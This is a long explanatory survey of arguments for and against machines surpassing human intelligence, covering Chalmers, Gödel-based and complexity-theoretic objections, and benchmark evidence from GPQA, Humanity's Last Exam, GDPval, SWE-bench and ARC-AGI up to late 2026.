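The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Our evolution is good evidence that a physical process can produce intelligence, but weaker evidence about how hard that is. That is because any species that wonders about this must come from a lineage in which intelligence evolved, even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion. Chalmers acknowledges that a critic could reject the argument by holding that evolution needed enormous luck.

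### From parity to superiority

Both arguments support only the claim that machines could match humans. The brain proves that a physical object can think as well as a human. Nobody has found an object that thinks better than a human in every respect, so the case that machines could surpass humans needs another premise.

Chalmers's premise is that people will create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible because, as he points out, better sex does not lead to more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Language models have improved in this way so far, but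 that does not prove that the same methods will make them better than the best human researchers.

Machines could also outperform humans through speed and copying. If a program could do the work of one good mathematician, its owner could run it on faster computers and make a thousand copies, whereas educating a second mathematician takes more than twenty years. Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence. A thousand fast copies would prove more theorems than the mathematician, but they might never have an idea that she could not have had, given enough time.

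Anyone who thinks that machines can match humans but never surpass them has to explain why intelligence should stop at the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit on intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts, but engineers face neither restriction when they build a data centre. In chess and Go, the best human play turned out to be well below what is possible.

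### Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that machines cannot even match humans relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Suppose that a set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, that a computer could list them, and that they contain no contradiction. Gödel showed that some true statement of arithmetic cannot be proved from those axioms. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this against mechanical theories of the mind in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out Lucas's reasoning, which has these steps:

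1. Suppose that the human mind is equivalent to a formal system M.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence G(M) that is true but that M cannot prove.
3. Humans can recognise that G(M) is true.
4. Therefore humans can do something that M cannot, and the mind is not equivalent to M.

The weakest premise is that humans can recognise the truth of G(M). Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(M) is true if M is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, and M can normally prove that conditional statement too. To outdo M, a person would have to know that M is consistent. But M is supposed to be a complete description of human mathematical ability, which nobody has written down and which might be far too long to check. Experts have missed contradictions in much shorter systems, including the logical foundation for arithmetic that Gottlob Frege spent years developing. Bertrand Russell told him of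 the contradiction in 1902. In 1950, Turing had already replied to a similar objection that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their arguments would not rule out machines that surpass humans. Penrose believes that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that it is a physical mechanism. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. And a person who could see that G(M) is true might still be worse than M at everything else. *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on the theory of computation, adds that computers are now getting good at mathematics. It says it is too early to declare Lucas and Penrose empirically wrong, but expects that they will turn out to be.

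### The claim that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that human thought may be a form of computation. If it is, some program behaves as humans do. The paper claims that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with something that a human might do in it. A string of n binary digits describes the situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the human-like ones for situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, within a fixed limit on length, that satisfies:

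Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If two out of ten possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some power of 1/n. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as its probability of success is not negligible.

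The proof compares Ingenia's task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample inputs with yes-or-no answers and is promised that either an efficient program below a certain length predicts every answer, or no program below that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable under standard but unproven assumptions, meaning that the time any method needs to solve it grows unmanageably as the problem gets larger.

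Van Rooij and her co-authors then suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. They feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, run it many times, and test the resulting programs on new samples. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If it doesn't, almost certainly no perfect program exists. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that do not capture human cognition.

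In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof. Van Rooij and her co-authors describe Ingenia's task with D as a distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no method can quickly learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already accepted, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people playing chess make legal moves, so a learning method can ignore most of the distributions that the proof includes.

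Guerzhoy argues that the proof must be wrong because it would also rule out things machines can already do. He replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of images. The steps stay the same, so the proof would also show that machines cannot learn to label those photographs, which they have done successfully since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

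Protein folding is a similar case. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* points out that the general problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast method to solve every instance. But the proteins in nature are a small and regular part of the full range, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many of them. Computational Complexity's blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes more broadly that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the benefits people would expect from fast solutions to such problems, yet cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

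Someone could try to repair the proof by defining human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is still too hard to learn. People might, for instance, carry out algorithms whose results no learning method could predict, such as those used in cryptography. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to run such algorithms, and that learning may be much easier if the data include their written steps. He doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human cognition. His rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof.

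Requiring Ingenia to produce human-like behaviour is also a problem that no repair would fix, because a machine can surpass humans without imitating them. Stockfish, for example, would play worse chess if it chose its moves the way people do.

### Complex systems

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith claim a different kind of mathematical proof. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to reproduce its behaviour. Since a computer can run only what mathematics can express, they conclude that no computer can equal human intelligence.

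Their description of complex systems is largely fair. Small differences can have large effects, and the system keeps changing, so past observations may be a poor guide to its future. Their premise that engineers must model the brain to match what it does is weaker, since aircraft designers did not need a mathematical model of a bird. Even an emulation of a brain would only have to behave as intelligently as some person might. It would not have to predict what one particular person will say, just as a weather simulation can produce a realistic storm without correctly predicting the date of the next one.

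Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a machine trained on past data will fail when the world changes, which is a serious concern for systems whose parameters stay fixed after training. But people also learn from a limited past, so the concern gives no reason to think that only a brain can adapt. Their book, which came out a few months before ChatGPT, also has a chapter on why machines will not master human language. Whether today's models have mastered language is debatable, but they can hold conversations on almost any subject even though nobody has a complete mathematical model of conversation.

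### Diminishing returns and slow experiments

Machines might surpass humans without causing an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, capability will grow more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers contrasts this with a case in which the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total increase would then never exceed about 21 per cent. If the gains shrank more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the original 10 per cent, and so on, capability would grow without limit, but a hundredfold increase would take more than 10^19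 generations.

These figures assume that capability is a single quantity, which may not be true. Chalmers therefore gives another version of the argument that needs only one self-improving ability, such as programming. Better programmers would write systems even better at programming. Other abilities would improve too if they depend on programming or if better programmers can build systems that have them. So a machine could become vastly better at programming but improve much less at, say, settling disputes between people.

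Greater speed could make up for some of the diminishing returns. In a 1996 article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, imagined that computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once machines do the research, each doubling halves the time they need for the next. Speed would then double infinitely many times within 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would prevent this, and Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete.

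In support of proportionality, Chalmers points out that Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this compares two people working at the same time, whereas returns diminish over time because later problems are harder. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers. Companies could add machine researchers much faster, so the result depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the problems get harder. This is an empirical question, so it matters how much AI research machines already do.

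Experiments can also slow progress. In an article for Arab News, *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey compares discovery to a chain with weak links. A machine might speed up the early stages of medical research, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, regulatory approval and large-scale manufacturing. If developing a drug takes ten years, six of them spent on trials, it would still take six years even if a machine did everything else instantly. Frey adds that much practical knowledge is not written down. Delegations from several countries visited Henry Ford's factories because they could not learn his production methods from blueprints.

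These are good reasons to doubt a sudden explosion in every field, but they do not show that humans would stay ahead. Human researchers have to wait for the same trials, so a machine that was better at choosing which drugs to test would still make more discoveries. Such delays affect AI research less because most of its experiments are programs, although the largest can take months and require scarce chips.

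Frey also objects that machines would have to outperform people who are using those machines, and that people will still notice things that machines miss. In 2023, for example, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into unusual positions. However, the researchers had found this weakness by training another program to look for it. The episode is therefore better evidence that a machine can beat every champion and still have a serious weakness than that humans will always be the ones to find such weaknesses.

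### Does any impossibility proof stand?

No published argument proves that machines cannot surpass humans. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) surveys many other limits on AI that mathematicians have proved. The "no free lunch" theorems, for instance, show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. This applies equally to human learning, so it gives people no advantage. Other results in the survey concern whether people can predict, explain or contain what an AI system does, but a system could be hard to predict and still be more capable than people.

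Anyone trying to prove from computational difficulty that machines could not surpass humans also has to explain how humans came to exist. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, considers the view that no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language. If physical processes nevertheless produced humans, then either the problems that computer scientists consider intractable are tractable, or human language was an exponentially unlikely accident. The second possibility is consistent, but it is a lot to believe in order to rule out intelligent machines. The dilemma doesn't apply to the narrower claim that language models cannot learn enough from a feasible amount of text, and Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments depend on this claim.

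Success is not inevitable just because nobody has proved it impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that something possible in principle can still be infeasible in practice, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. If the brain is a machine, Chalmers's argument makes it likely that machines can match humans, and it would be surprising if they could go no further. But the argument does not show that language models are the kind of machine that will match or surpass us.

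## How far have machines come on routine knowledge?

Machines have made the most progress on exam questions, less on professionals' everyday tasks, and the least on projects that take a professional several days. The evidence also becomes harder to judge in that order, because a computer can mark a multiple-choice answer, but a person needs some time to decide whether an architect's drawings are good.

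### Examination questions

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a standard test of advanced scientific knowledge that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers, so someone guessing at random would get about 25 per cent right. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65 per cent correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, although they averaged more than half an hour per question and could search the web freely.

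Most testers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts who checked them answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on it when the benchmark came out. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 96.3 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives the experts' 65 per cent as the human score on Diamond. That figure comes from the full set, and experts would probably score higher on Diamond because it leaves out every question that either checking expert got wrong. But the experts only answered questions in their own field, while the model answered questions in all three sciences.

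The benchmark has little left to measure. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists three models within one percentage point of each other at about 95 per cent, and says the company no longer runs the test on new models. Each question is worth half a point, so the leading models differ by only a few questions, and some of their remaining errors may be due to faults in the questions.

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to write a test that machines would take longer to master. They offered $500,000 in prizes and collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions. Each question had to have a short, unambiguous answer that its author knew and that a web search would not quickly reveal. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 are closed, according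 to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronouncing Hebrew.

The contributors tested each question on several leading models before submitting it. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model succeeded. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, which two rounds of human review reduced to a final set of 2,500 in over a hundred subjects.

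This filter explains part of the low scores at the start. OpenAI's o1, one of the models used to reject easy questions, scored 8.0 per cent. The best result in early 2025 was 13.4 per cent, by o3-mini on the questions without images. By September 2026 the best text-only score was 61.4 per cent. Even with an artificially low start, the models still had to learn to answer about half of a set of questions chosen because earlier models had failed to answer them.

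Scores are unlikely to reach 100 per cent. Phan and colleagues had other experts check a sample of 200 questions, and estimated that experts would disagree with the official answers to 15.4 per cent of the public set. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18 per cent. Some of those official answers are probably wrong, while others may depend on an old paper or on laboratory experience that the checkers lacked.

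A high score mainly shows that a model knows a very broad range of established facts and methods. Some of the mathematics problems also require long chains of reasoning, so the test measures more than memory. But it excludes open-ended questions and covers only the first two steps of the five-step scale. Phan and colleagues themselves wrote that high accuracy alone would not suggest that a model could do research autonomously.

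### Professional tasks and whole projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether models can produce work that a client would pay for, such as a set of accounts, rather than whether they know the rules of accounting. It covers 44 occupations, done mostly on computers, from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck.

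For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human's product with the models' products without being told which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. Graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. They may sometimes have guessed which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

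Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published much poorer results in the same month, in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought samples of past work from freelancers and assembled 240 complete projects, including animations, product designs, architectural plans and computer games. AI agents received the client's brief and input files for each project. Three evaluators decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six.

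| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a professional needs | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, videos, 3D models, data work |
| What the graders decide | Which unlabelled product is better | Whether a client would accept the machine's product in place of the professional's |
| Best result in October 2025 | 47.6% wins or ties | 2.5% of projects |
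| Best later result | No comparable figure | 15.8% of projects |

The two results are compatible because the benchmarks contain different work. GDPval has a large share of writing and office documents, which suit a system trained on text. The freelance projects take four times as long on average and often require the agent to look at or listen to what it has made. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Nearly 18 per cent of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files. The agents did much better on sound editing, logos, reports and interactive charts.

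A project also fails if any essential part of it fails. An agent might do nine-tenths of an animation well and still earn nothing, because the client cannot use an unfinished film. The low percentage therefore shows how much work an employer can hand over entirely, but it is a poor guide to how much time an agent could save a freelancer who fixes its mistakes.

Agents have since improved on the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the best rate as 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Decoder reported the figure as 16.1 per cent. This result came less than eight months after the first ones, but the newer models also had better harnesses, so not all of the improvement is due to the models themselves.

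GDPval's 47.6 per cent is a year old and almost certainly too low for the models of late 2026. Patwardhan and colleagues found that successive OpenAI models improved at a roughly steady rate, and that better instructions alone raised GPT-5's result by five points. Artificial Analysis still runs newer models on the tasks, but it rates them with Elo scores, as in chess. These scores rank the models but don't show how often each one matches a professional.

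A model with a perfect score on either benchmark would still be untested on much of a real job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Somebody has already decided what the client needs and collected the right files. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models less context, performance fell. Both benchmarks also exclude work that depends on talking to other people, including most of what a manager does.

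Long tasks remain difficult even when the outcome is easy to check. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* contains 122 professional workflows from 55 sub-industries. The best agent listed, which runs Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6 per cent.

### Programming

Researchers have measured programming more than any other professional skill, because they can check a program by running it. For several years the usual test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. It has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests, some of which check that nothing else has broken.

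The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI, which had created this 500-problem version of SWE-bench with software engineers in 2024, investigated whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and that at least six engineers reviewed each one.

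They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. Some hidden tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

About 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, are flawed. If the rest are sound, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent. The leading models were therefore close to the highest score they could legitimately get.

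The models' scores were also inflated because the problems and their solutions were public and ended up in the training text, although the models' makers may not have intended this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for certain problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a feature that it remembered from a later version of the software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

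OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic problems. It had found less leakage there than in the older benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Leading models' scores on the public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too. Because less had leaked, this rise is better evidence that models have improved at programming than the last few points gained on the older benchmark.

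### Confident errors and inconsistent results

People can usually admit when they don't know an answer, but language models often give fluent, false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. Phan and colleagues measured part of this problem by asking each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100 per cent. A well-calibrated model is right on about half of the questions for which it states 50 per cent confidence. The calibration error is roughly the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of answers it gets right.

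All eight models tested had calibration errors of 73 points or more. GPT-4o answered 2.7 per cent of the questions correctly and had an error of 89 points, so it must typically have reported about 90 per cent confidence in answers that were nearly always wrong.

These figures exaggerate the problem, because the contributors kept questions that models got wrong. People would also look overconfident if tested only on questions that had already fooled people like them. The figures also come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they can't be applied to the models of late 2026. But hallucination is still a practical concern. Patwardhan and colleagues found that every model they examined sometimes invented data or miscalculated. In one of its legal benchmarks, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

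Models can also succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, which an average score does not show. A model that scores 80 per cent might always solve the same four-fifths of the tasks, or it might solve each task four times out of five. In the first case, an employer could give the remaining tasks to people. In the second, the chance of eight successes in a row would be 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent, if the attempts were independent. This is why researchers who estimate time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete, also give a success rate.

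Both Humanity's Last Exam and the programming audit show signs of the second pattern. Models later got a few of the questions they had failed during filtering right, which Phan and colleagues attribute mostly to chance variation between attempts. In the audit, about 56 of the 138 problems had no serious flaw, yet o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Some of these may have been too hard for it on every attempt. Neither study was designed to measure reliability, and both used models that newer ones have replaced.

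### More code, but not much more software

If models program so well, people who use them should produce far more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

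Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a program. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more finished versions. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any.

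Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the machine's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight at some stage of production, the output of that stage is:

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

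Suppose that code and human effort have equal weight and both start at 1, so that output is also 1. If code increases to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to no more than 1.26. The equal weights are an illustration, but for any weights the gain has a limit as long as people do a necessary part of the work.

The study was not a randomised experiment, so developers who adopt new tools may differ from those who do not. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their earlier activity and found no difference in trend before adoption, which eases this concern. They could not observe software that companies write for internal use, and they measured quality only indirectly. They also could not tell whether the new apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet.

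The gap between 180 and 30 per cent is partly due to how organisations review and release software, which may take years to change. It is also partly due to the models' limited reliability. People review a model's code because it may contain errors, so a more reliable model would need less review.

### Which humans have machines passed?

On exam questions, machines have clearly passed the typical adult, and on the sciences in GPQA they have probably passed the typical expert too. They have also passed every individual in breadth. The best model answers just over three-fifths of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which surely nobody could do without help. But the best specialists can still answer some questions that the models cannot, since each question the best model missed was written by someone who knew the intended answer.

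In 2025, the best model performed almost as well as experienced professionals on short office tasks with complete instructions. Newer models may well have passed them, but confirming this would require another blind comparison with human work. Experts remain far ahead on whole freelance projects. However, the Remote Labor Index compares one machine with a different specialist for each project, and few people could both animate a film and design a machine part. A typical adult without the relevant training might complete fewer than 15.8 per cent of the projects.

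None of these tests compares machines with a whole organisation. The closest evidence is from software, where people and machines work together and the people still determine how much gets released.

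## How well do machines solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

A model may pass an examination because it reasons well or because it has learned from a vast number of similar questions, and the mark alone cannot tell us which. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, wrote that experimenters can "buy" any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, the definition comes to roughly this:

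intelligence = average over many tasks of: difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Prior knowledge is what the system had at the start, and experience is the information it took in while learning. If two students with no relevant knowledge reach the same mark, one after 10 worked examples and the other after 10,000, the first is a thousand times more efficient by Chollet's definition. An excellent score on GPQA is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense, because a language model has processed far more science than any chemist could read in a lifetime.

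Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter did for environments, so nobody can calculate them exactly. His definition of intelligence is also narrower than the ordinary one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

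### A puzzle with three examples

Chollet's practical solution was a benchmark on which prior study should not help. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In an invented puzzle of this kind, the first example shows a blue outline with one red cell inside, next to an empty green outline. Red then fills the blue outline, and the green one stays empty. The solver might guess that blue outlines always fill with red. In the second example, a yellow outline contains a green cell and a red outline contains a blue cell. Green fills the yellow outline and blue fills the red one, so the fill must take its colour from the cell inside. In the third example, an outline with a gap in one side contains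 a blue cell, and nothing changes.

The test grid has a closed L-shaped outline with an orange cell inside, and an incomplete square outline with a green cell inside. The correct answer fills the L with orange and leaves the square alone. None of the three examples contained an L or anything orange. From those examples, the solver has to see groups of cells as objects, distinguish inside from outside, and reject several simpler rules. Chollet restricted the puzzles to basic notions like these, which he considered close to what people are born with.

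For several years, programs did badly on the puzzles. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private ones by trying combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models that only predict text also did poorly, and still did in March 2026. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the benchmarks.

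### Imitation and innovation in children

Psychologists found a similar weakness with everyday objects. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) compared young children, adults and language models on problems where the usual tool was missing. In one problem, they had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot. The models were good at saying which object goes with a compass, but chose the useful object less often than people did.

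Yiu and colleagues argued that such models are cultural technologies that, like writing or libraries, pass on what people already know. They distinguished imitation, which reproduces patterns in what others have said or done, from innovation, which requires finding out how the world works. However, choosing the teapot is only step 2 on the five-step scale.

The experiment tested models from early 2023, so its results can't be used to judge those of late 2026. A fair repeat would need new problems, because newer models may have learned the published answers from their training text.

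### Fast progress on the grids

The breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 came from models that write out long reasoning before they answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a large jump in score by a preview of OpenAI's o3, in tests that included 100 private puzzles. The model had not seen the private puzzles, but OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so it had practised on the format.

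ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids of the earlier test but required solvers to combine several rules. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 on the earlier test. In May 2025 the best AI score was 3.0 per cent. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

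### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. A language model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win, so it has to experiment. In one game, the player must get through a maze and then learn to deal with guards and moving patrols.

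The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go" from the games. They also rejected games that a program pressing keys at random could win too often. Only 25 of the games are public. The 110 private games are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public ones should have limited use.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs, including those spent on working out the rules:

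level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished that level on their first attempt. If it is 10, a machine that takes 20 actions gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Time spent thinking does not affect the score. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a machine can earn only a little extra credit for beating the human figure.

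ARC Prize correctly says that humans can solve every game, but the designers required only two of the ten members of the public who tried each game to finish it. Players score nothing for a level they give up on, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. That estimate conflicts with Alberto's claim in a newsletter article, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that humans reliably score above 90 per cent.

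The best models started near zero and passed that level within six months. The table gives their scores on the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

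An EconoTimes article of 28 October 2026 still gave the same two scores for Astra.

### Two harnesses, two scores

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness is a simple interface that is the same for every company's model. After each move, it keeps the notes the model wrote in its reply and discards the private reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning, and shortens the record when it gets too long.

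OpenAI started the dispute in July by complaining that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh after every move, and that the official harness dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3 per cent with the official harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI turned on the two memory features it uses in its own products.

Chollet largely accepted the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. ARC Prize had good reason to exclude such harnesses. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and 0 on another when it used a harness that Duke University researchers had designed around a few public games. Its success on the first game was mostly due to the researchers'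 own understanding of that game.

The Standard harness gives the better comparison over time, because ARC Prize has used it since the release. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9, and so credited the new model with an improvement that partly came from the harness. The Decoder's headline comparison has a similar fault, because Sol's 38.3 per cent came from the easier public games and Opus 5's 30.2 per cent from the private ones.

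The Provider Adapter allows a fairer comparison between machines and people, because the human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move and would probably have played badly if they had. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", so most of the gap between its two scores seems to be due to memory. Even Astra's Standard score, which came from harder games, is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

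### Adaptation or practice?

The simplest explanation of these scores is that machines have learned to adapt to new problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves should come next. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reports that it had wrongly predicted machines would need many more actions than people, even when they won.

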